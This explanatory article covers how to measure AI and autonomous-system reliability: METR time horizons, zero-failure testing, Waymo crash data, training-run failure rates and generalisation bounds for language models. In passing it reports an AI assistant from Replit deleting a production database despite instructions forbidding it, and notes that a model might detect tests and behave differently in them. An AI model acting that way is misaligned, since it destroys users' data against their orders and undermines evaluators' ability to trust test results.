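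Agents can also notice and repair their errors. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and has an independent 90% chance of repairing each one. Errors then remain on 0.1% of steps, and the agent completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without repairs. With a 99% chance of repair, it completes the task about 99% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, attributes the growing length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. So multiplying first-try success rates can badly underestimate how often a capable agent completes a long task.

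When a step can't be undone, the success rate that matters is the one on the first try. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

### Time horizons at 50%, 80% and 99%

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators run each task six times, then fit a curve relating success to task length.

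*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes from METR's report that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. If errors occurred independently at a constant rate per minute of task length, the 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes. GPT-5's success rate therefore changed more gradually with task length than that model predicts.

One likely reason is that tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had independently had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded six times out of six on only 1.6% of tasks. A 50% success rate at this length therefore includes both tasks the model fails every time and tasks it fails only sometimes.

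Horizons have since grown much longer, and the estimates have become less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

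Higher success rates create the opposite problem, because they require very short tasks. The curve METR fits, an S-shaped function of the logarithm of task length, gives a horizon at success rate $p$ of

$$t_p=t_{50}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length. GPT-5's two published horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.81. Extending the curve to higher success rates gives the following lengths, next to those for a constant error rate:

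| Success rate | METR's type of curve | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 99.99% | 0.1 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and they differ by a factor of four at 99% and twelve at 99.99%. Nobody can design a software task that takes a person a tenth of a second. METR says that measuring even a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, that they would have to be very short, and that the result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred is broken, it alone accounts for the 1% of failures that a 99% horizon allows. METR forecasts that horizons at higher reliability levels will follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar.

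The shape of the curve is in doubt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in that range, so a small change in ability can move it a long way. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the usual variation between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the growth rate is better established than any single horizon.

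Horizons on real work may be much shorter than those on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with a projection of METR's results based on a general index of AI capability. The projected 80% horizon for September 2026 is 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's own figure for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. But Naam also discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible for any system. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would never exceed 80%. The comparison is therefore good evidence that benchmark horizons don't carry over directly to office work, but weaker evidence of how large the difference is.

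### When an average is enough

One objection is that many apparent failures are errors in the benchmark. A separate check found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the original τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose significantly, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve.

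A wrong answer key makes the same correct answer count as a failure on every attempt, so it lowers pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together. It can't explain why a model gives the keyed answer on one attempt and a different one on the next, although an ambiguous question might. Bad labels therefore account for some of the missing accuracy but little of the gap between pass@k and pass^k. They matter more as models improve. If 2% of questions have wrong keys, a perfect model scores 98%, and the benchmark can't measure any failure rate below 2%. Reliability rankings of agents have similar weaknesses. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) finds that they can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

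A second objection is that many users need only an average. If every failure does the same amount of harm $c$ and the harms add up, the expected harm from $n$ queries is $n(1-\text{pass@}1)\,c$, whether the failures are random or fixed. For a tool that suggests titles for emails, the two models with 90% scores are equally good. Rabanser and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They note that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. They consider an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks potentially useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

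The formula stops working when one failure ruins a whole chain of steps, or when a few failures do far more harm than the others. It also needs an estimate of pass@1 accurate enough for the decision. Humanity's First Exam collects 3,264 answers per model, six for each prompt, which is too few to tell a failure probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

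## How many tests without a failure show that failures are rare?

If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about $3/n$. Showing that the probability is at most one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, about 900 times the 3,264 answers that Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam collects from each model. In the 1990s, aviation engineers worked out what this means for very strict safety targets. Driverless taxis have now driven far enough to settle some safety claims but not others.

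### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability $p$, so it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5%, a clean run would have been a surprising piece of luck, and testers can rule out that value of $p$ with 95% confidence. The largest value they can't rule out solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

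Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 100 tests without a failure, it gives a limit of 3%, close to the exact limit of 2.95%. After ten, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 25.9%.

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, 4.6/n at 99% and 6.9/n at 99.9%. Raising the confidence therefore takes relatively few extra tests, but a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many. Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests, but Arief, Huang and colleagues warn in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) that it can also underestimate the probability of a rare failure without any visible sign.

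A failure during testing raises the limit without making the test useless. The exact version, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, works for any number of failures $k$. Its upper limit $U$ is the failure probability at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

When failures are rare, $U$ is close to a constant divided by $n$:

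| Failures seen | 95% upper limit | Tests needed to claim one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 16.96/n | 17.0 million |

A system whose true failure probability is half the claimed limit has only a 22% chance of getting through three million tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, its true failure probability must be about 58 times lower than the limit.

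Testers also have to fix the number of tests in advance and report every attempt. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system, all with a failure probability at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes. If the developer reports only that one, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

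Civil aviation has a much stricter target. A failure that could destroy an aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years, and a thousand would need about 342 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA looked for a way to avoid this much testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and didn't find one. Models that extrapolate from a falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs still needed far too much testing. They also considered having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version failed once in a thousand hours, independently of the others, all three would fail in the same hour only once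 in a billion hours. But testers can't confirm independence at such low rates without about as much testing as the original target requires. The same problem arises when a second AI model checks a chatbot's answers. If each fails once in a thousand times, the pair fails once in a million only if the checker's mistakes are independent of the chatbot's.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London approached the problem from the other side, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how much a clean record says about the future. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$, so the chance of $t$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Suppose also that before testing every value of $\lambda$ seems equally plausible, which is one form of what statisticians call a vague prior. After $t$ clean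 hours, Bayes' rule gives $\lambda$ the probability density $te^{-\lambda t}$. The chance of a further $s$ clean hours is then

$$\int_0^\infty te^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda s}\,d\lambda=\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

When $s=t$, this probability is one half. After one year without a failure, the chance of another is 50%, and the chance of ten more in a row is 9%. An operator would need 99 years without a failure to be 99% sure that the next year will also have none.

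The figure depends on the prior. A common alternative prior gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the chance of a second year without a failure to 71%. Both figures are far below the certainty that aviation requires.

Aviation regulators therefore approve software largely based on how its makers specify, develop and check it. This approach is harder to apply to deep learning. According to the National Academies, a learned component is specified by a set of training examples rather than by a written description of what it must do, as a traditional component would be. They also say that formal methods don't scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

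### What prior evidence can add

The 50% result assumes that nobody knew anything about the system before the test. Engineers usually do know something, but they can easily be too optimistic when turning that knowledge into a full probability distribution. Littlewood, Strigini and other reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the engineer states only a confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is at most some low value $\varepsilon$. The method then uses the least favourable distribution that fits this statement.

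Suppose the goal is to show that $p$ is at most $b$, a limit higher than $\varepsilon$. In the least favourable case, $p$ is exactly $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$, and otherwise it is just above $b$, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After $n$ clean tests, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(p\le b)\;\ge\;\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

With $b$ at one in a million and $\varepsilon$ at one in ten million, 95% confidence takes the following number of clean tests:

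| Prior confidence that $p$ is at most one in ten million | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | none |

Prior evidence saves a lot of testing only if it is already strong. If the engineer is 50% confident before testing that failures are rare, the prior evidence saves no tests compared with the rule of three. If the engineer is already 95% confident, they have assumed what the tests were meant to show.

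If an engineer is 90% sure before testing that a system has no faults, then after a clean run, the chance that another run of the same length will also be clean is at least 97%, however the other 10% is spread over possible failure rates. That belief can be reasonable for a short, simple program, but it is hard to defend for a language model that samples its answers and gives some probability to every possible token.

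For deep learning, the difficulty is finding evidence that justifies a high $\theta$. Dong, Huang and colleagues try to supply this evidence for image classifiers and similar components in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They measure how reliably a classifier gives the right label in small regions of the input space, then weight each region by how often the system will receive inputs from it. Some of them had earlier added a Bayesian method to a reliability study of self-driving cars, but they acknowledge that they did not say where the prior knowledge should come from.

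### 275 million miles

In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's conclusion that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This is the rule of three again, since $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$ is about 275 million. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that RAND's paper mentions neither of the 1993 aerospace papers.

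The figure depends on what counts as a failure. A single crash can kill several people, and the blog Driverless Future argues for counting fatal crashes instead of deaths. That gives 291 million miles, or 67 million if 50% confidence is enough.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes many more miles. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take five billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths on average, and a fleet 20% safer would cause about 44. Chance typically moves a count of 44 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing.

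In 2016 these distances were far out of reach, since no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of street in the same cities. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences:

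| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

The data clearly support the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in these places. Even for serious injuries, where Waymo had three crashes, the 95% upper limit is 7.75 crashes, or 13% of the number expected from human drivers. Errors in the human figures would have to be very large to reverse this result. For the broadest category, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

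Waymo says, however, that it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even with no deaths, Waymo's mileage would fall just short of RAND's threshold. One death would raise the threshold to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark here because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

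Other evidence makes a low death rate plausible. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who caused it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. That could justify some prior confidence, but reconstructing crashes that humans caused can't reveal a new kind of crash that only a computer would cause.

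An outside study supports the general picture. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

Phil Koopman (2025), a safety engineer in the same discussion as Ladkin, warns of biased comparisons and of "risk transfer", in which overall safety improves while some group becomes less safe. Waymo's figures don't show risk transfer among the groups it reports. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians and 86% for cyclists. The smallest clear improvement was in front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, at 48%.

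### New cities and new software

The rule of three assumes that every mile tests the same system under the same conditions. Waymo's miles come from five areas, and in three of them it recorded no crashes with serious injuries. Waymo reports a reduction of 100% in each, but the evidence is much stronger in some than in others:

| Area | Driverless miles | Human rate per million miles | 95% upper limit for Waymo |
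|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Atlanta the upper limit is above the human rate. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes on average over the same distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by chance.

Early figures from a new city can also look bad. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the only city in the Insurance Institute's data where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo's data up to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two results don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and kinds of crash, but they show why a rate from Phoenix is weak evidence about the next city. Waymo (2025) at first left Atlanta out of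 its comparison because the cars had driven too few miles there.

Software updates raise the same difficulty for the whole fleet. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because each version alone has too few. It argues that recent versions account for most of the total because the fleet has grown so fast. Quartz (2026) reports a total of more than 220 million miles by March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in the three months up to then. If a new version had run on every car for those three months, it would have had about 34 injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate, compared with 189 for human drivers. That is enough data to detect a serious decline in safety. But 50 million miles without a death would only limit the death rate to about six per 100 million miles, more than five times the human average. A claim about deaths for one version therefore depends on data from older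 versions and on the assumption that updates don't make the cars more dangerous.

### Counting a language model's clean tests

Test volume is less of an obstacle for language models, since many copies can run at once. The assistant from the earlier example gets a million queries a day, so it receives three million in three days. Showing that a system has at most one expected failure per day takes three days of traffic without a failure, however large that traffic is. If the test uses live traffic, real users are exposed to any failures.

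A bigger obstacle is that test items are rarely independent. Angell and colleagues collected 3.13 million answers from each model, about the number needed for a claim of one in a million, but these were 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests. Suppose 1% of all requests have a 1% chance of a harmful answer and the rest have none, so the overall failure probability is one in 10,000. Testers would expect 313 failures in 3.13 million independent queries. With only 313 requests, there is a 4% chance that the sample contains none of the dangerous ones, in which case even a billion answers to those requests would show no failures.

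Survey statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per request and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same request. In this example $\rho$ is about 0.01, so the 3.13 million answers are worth about 31,000 independent ones. A clean result would then support a limit of about one in 10,000. If nothing is known about the correlation, testers can rely only on the number of requests, and the limit rises to 3/313, or about 1%.

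NIST's distinction between a benchmark's own questions and the wider population also applies here. More answers to the same queries can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of queries. For a claim about ordinary traffic, three million different queries with one answer each are far better evidence than 313 queries with 10,000 answers each. The queries must also come from that traffic, and even a perfect sample would be misleading if the model detects tests and behaves differently in them.

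The count of tests without a failure starts again with every new model. Developers release one every few months, and they change system prompts and safety filters in between. A clean record from the old version is only prior evidence about the new one, and its value depends on how past updates turned out. If one update in five has pushed the failure probability above the limit, an engineer can't reasonably start with more than 80% confidence that the next one will stay within it.

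### When the unit is a training run

Updates also raise the question of how often training itself goes wrong. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular task, involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. The same procedure can therefore produce a good model on one run and a useless one on the next. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, propose that developers publish a limit on how often this happens. Their "failure-rate claim" covers a recipe, which includes the base model, the data, the software and the training settings:

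$$\Pr_{h\sim\mathcal R}\big[S(h)<\tau\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

$h$ is a model from a new run of recipe $\mathcal R$, $S(h)$ is its test score, $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable score and $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of runs that the user will allow to fail. Each training run counts as one test, and the Clopper-Pearson limit applies as before. To show with 90% confidence that at most 10% of runs fail, a developer needs 22 runs without a failure. A 5% limit at 95% confidence requires 59 such runs, and a 1% limit at 99% confidence requires 459.

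Almost nobody publishes failure rates for fine-tuned models. In a sample of 300 model descriptions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, Choi and colleagues found none that gave a failure rate and only three that reported more than one run. They then ran 36 recipes for training models to detect made-up answers, 59 times each, for a total of 2,124 runs. They counted a run as a failure if the model scored below 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. One recipe had a mean score of 0.884, but 12 of its 59 runs failed, some with scores close to 0.50. Of the 27 recipes with a mean above 0.70, 15 failed in more than one run in ten.

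Only nine recipes were approved using the exact limit. This test is cautious: a recipe with three failures in 59 runs, an observed failure rate of 5%, missed approval because its upper limit was 11%, above the 10% tolerance. But when Choi and colleagues based each decision on half of a recipe's runs and checked it against the other half, recipes approved using the limit exceeded the tolerance in 0.6% of cases, compared with 48% for those approved on their mean score.

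These results didn't carry over to new data. A recipe based on BERT-base, a small language model, had no failures in 59 runs on the original data, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue data with the same training settings. Choi and colleagues therefore treat new data as a new recipe that needs its own runs. This is practical for small models. On their hardware, 59 runs took less than seven minutes for BERT-base and about 2.6 hours for a model with 14 billion weights. But training a leading commercial model from scratch even 22 times would be far too expensive.

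The proposal could be useful to regulators. Choi and colleagues note that, from December 2027 at the earliest, the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare the accuracy users can expect, but doesn't prescribe how to measure it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for retraining a medical device before the retraining happens. Both the declaration and the plan could include a limit on failed runs, although outsiders can't confirm that a developer has counted every run.

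A failed run here is one that produces a model with a poor average score. A recipe could pass this test every time and still produce models that give a harmful answer once in 10,000 queries, because a test set of 500 examples, like the one in these experiments, would usually include no query that gets such an answer.

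## Can learning theory and scaling laws predict performance on new data?

Researchers can use learning theory to prove an upper limit on a network's average error on new data, and scaling laws to forecast a language model's average loss before training it. The proven limits for large networks used to be vacuous and are now informative but still loose. The forecasts are more useful in practice, but they are not proven. Both methods concern averages, so they help little with a failure that occurs once in a million queries.

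### The generalisation gap

A network usually makes more errors on new examples than on the examples it learned from. The difference is called the generalisation gap. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, split the expected loss on new data into three parts:

$$\text{loss on new data}=\text{irreducible loss}+\text{approximation gap}+\text{generalisation gap}.$$

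The irreducible loss is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The approximation gap is the network's additional loss on its training data. Together they make up the training loss, which developers can measure. Developers can therefore add a proven limit on the generalisation gap to the training loss to get a limit on the loss on new data without a separate test set, as long as the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

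### Why counting weights fails

The classical bounds depend on what a network's design could represent. One measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that networks of a given design can label in every possible way. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) notes that the VC dimension is typically at least as large as the number of weights, so the resulting bound is vacuous unless there are more training examples than weights. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training examples, a first layer of just 72 units, which has about 56,000 weights, is enough to make the bound vacuous. Modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents.

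Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, identified a more basic problem than loose bounds. They showed that a network design that performs well on new images can also fit random labels. They trained an image classifier with 1.6 million weights on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It labelled 100% of the training images and 85.75% of new ones correctly. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same design again. It reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on new ones, which is no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

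The generalisation gap on CIFAR10 was about 14 percentage points with the real labels and 90 with the random ones. The design, the training method and the number of images were the same in both runs, so a bound that depends only on these must give the same limit for both. That limit must be at least 90 points to hold for the random labels, which makes it useless for the real ones. Rademacher complexity, another classical measure, fails more directly because it measures how well a design can fit random labels.

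Standard techniques to prevent memorisation don't explain the difference either. Turning on two of them raised the classifier's accuracy on new images only from 85.75% to 89.05%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as a learning algorithm that generalises well without having a simple model class. An informative bound has to take into account which network the training found.

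### Paying for every bit

One way to do this is to measure how briefly the trained network can be described. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, state the basic compression bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network $h$ in a finite collection satisfies

$$R(h)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}},\qquad \ln\frac{1}{P(h)}\le C(h)\ln 2+2\ln C(h).$$

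$R(h)$ is the expected loss on new data, and $\hat R(h)$ is the average loss on $n$ independent training examples. $\Delta$ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss, which is 1 if the loss counts errors. $P(h)$ is a weight that the theorist assigns to each network before seeing the data, and $C(h)$ is the length of the network's description in bits. The square-root term is the slack, the amount by which the bound exceeds the measured loss.

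The proof starts with a single network chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error exceeds its observed error by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. But training chooses the network after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for all candidates simultaneously. The proof gives each candidate a share $\delta P(h)$ of the allowed failure probability $\delta$, about 5%, and solves $e^{-2nt^2}=\delta P(h)$ for $t$. Networks with short descriptions get larger shares, so their $t$ is smaller. Because the bound covers every candidate, it still holds if a developer tries many and keeps the best, which would invalidate an ordinary test result.

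Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use this idea for AI judges that decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe. They keep an existing judge model fixed and describe only the changes that fine-tuning makes to it. In their smallest example, the changes to a judge with 8 billion weights take up 80 bits, made up of 32 numbers of 2 bits each and a 16-bit scale. With 300,567 training cases and 95% confidence, the terms are

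$$80\ln2\approx55.5,\qquad 2\ln80\approx8.8,\qquad \ln20\approx3.0,\qquad \sqrt{\frac{67.2}{2\times300{,}567}}\approx0.011.$$

So a judge that misclassifies 18% of its training cases would misclassify at most 19.1% of new ones. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter inequality and obtain limits of 16.9% to 22.6% for five judges on this dataset, so most of each limit comes from errors the judge actually makes. With standard LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, the changes take up at least 800,000 bits. The slack alone is about 96 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous.

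PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the same reasoning from single networks to probability distributions over networks. If $P$ is the distribution fixed in advance and $Q$ is the one chosen after training, the penalty $\ln(1/P(h))$ is replaced by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(Q\|P)$, which measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$.

Dziugaite and Roy used such a bound for networks with random noise added to their weights. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, $Q$ can be broad and the bound's penalty is small. On a two-category version of MNIST, they proved error limits of 16% to 22% for networks with far more weights than training images. These were the first informative limits of their kind for modern networks, but the measured error on held-out images was only about 3%.

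### From GPT-2 to LLaMA2-70B

Language models add two difficulties: their loss has no upper limit, and the tokens within a document are not independent. Lotfi and colleagues capped the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, and they counted each document as one case. They also trained GPT-2 from scratch in a restricted form with a very short description.

The resulting bound on the next-token loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing uniformly from the vocabulary. This means the model gives the correct token a typical probability of at least one in 4,450, instead of one in 50,000. The bound on its top-1 error, the share of tokens for which its most probable guess is wrong, was 96.41%. An ordinary GPT-2 had a measured loss of 4.35 bits, a typical probability of about one in 20, but its bound was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous because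 it is worse than uniform guessing. Only the restricted model therefore had a meaningful guarantee, and it often wrote ungrammatical text.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats tokens rather than documents as data points, which gives the bound far more data. The proof uses martingales, sequences in which each new step averages zero given everything before it. The difference between a token's expected loss and its actual loss is such a step, even when the tokens depend on one another. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound remains informative for models that take many more bits to describe, including LLaMA2 models rounded to 2 bits per weight without any special training.

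However, the bound covers only new draws of the next token in contexts from the dataset, not new contexts. It was also looser for the largest model, although larger models usually predict better. At 2 bits per weight, LLaMA2-70B takes about 140 billion bits to describe. By the formula above, that adds about 20 percentage points to the bound on its top-1 error, compared with 6 for the 7-billion-weight version. The bounds were 58.26% for the larger model and 47.50% for the smaller one.

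Finzi and colleagues reduced the slack with an inequality that takes into account how much the loss varies. They studied compute-optimal models, whose size and training data make the best use of a fixed computing budget, at about 20 tokens per weight. Their bound covers a smoothed model with weights rounded to $b$ bits:

$$R\;\le\;\hat R+\mathcal C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+\text{rounding loss},\qquad \mathcal C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln2.$$

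$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens, $V$ the vocabulary size, $\Sigma$ a measure of the variation in the loss, and $\hat R$ the training loss before rounding. In the typical case, with 3 bits per weight, the slack is about 1.8 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) on a training loss of about 2 nats. A bound of about 11 nats would be vacuous.

| Model covered by the bound | Bound on next-token loss | Uniform guessing |
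|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with 124 million weights, restricted during training | 12.12 bits | 15.62 bits |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits per weight | 4.28 bits | 14.97 bits |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits per weight | 6.39 bits | 14.97 bits |
| Typical compute-optimal model, 3 bits per weight | about 5.5 bits | about 15.6 bits |

The models use different data and vocabularies, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The GPT-2 row covers new documents, and the other three cover new tokens in known contexts.

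At a fixed number of bits per weight, the largest term in Finzi's bound, $\mathcal C\ln V$, doesn't shrink as compute-optimal models grow. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a shorter description of the model. A student model generates candidate training texts from a known random seed, a stronger teacher model selects one, and the student trains on it. Anyone who knows the seed can rebuild the student exactly from a list of which candidates were accepted, so the list fully describes the student. Each entry takes few bits if the teacher and student already make similar predictions, however many weights they have.

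For compute-optimal models, this takes about one bit per weight. That reduces the slack in Finzi's formula to roughly 0.7 nats, compared with 2.1 for a lossless version of 4-bit rounding. The number of bits per weight also falls as models grow, so the certified gap shrinks with size. If this trend continued indefinitely, the gap would vanish for very large models, but that is an extrapolation. The bound applies to the student's next-token loss, not its teacher's. Producing the list can be prohibitively slow, but the proof depends only on the list's length.

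Users care more about correct answers than about next-token loss. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the accuracy of a model trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. The proof treats the random numbers that select each token as part of the input, which makes the answer a fixed function of the input and allows the compression bound to apply. The model, a heavily compressed fine-tune of Qwen3.5-4B, kept 84–97% of the accuracy of a normally fine-tuned version. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. These are the most practical bounds in this line of work, but they hold only for tasks from the training distribution, and halving the main part of the gap requires four times as many training tasks.

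### Forecasts without proof

A scaling law is a formula fitted to the losses of models that developers have already trained. The Chinchilla law, as Finzi and colleagues present it, is

$$R(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Developers can estimate $E$, the irreducible loss, and the other constants from smaller training runs, then calculate the expected loss of a much larger model. If $\beta$ is 0.37, for example, ten times as much data cuts the last term by 57%. The lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computation follows a similar power law over many orders of magnitude. It depends strongly on the kind of data but only weakly on the network's design.

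Such forecasts have been very useful for deciding how large a model to train and on how much data. However, Finzi and colleagues say the reasons for the power law are not yet well understood. No theorem guarantees that the next model will follow the curve.

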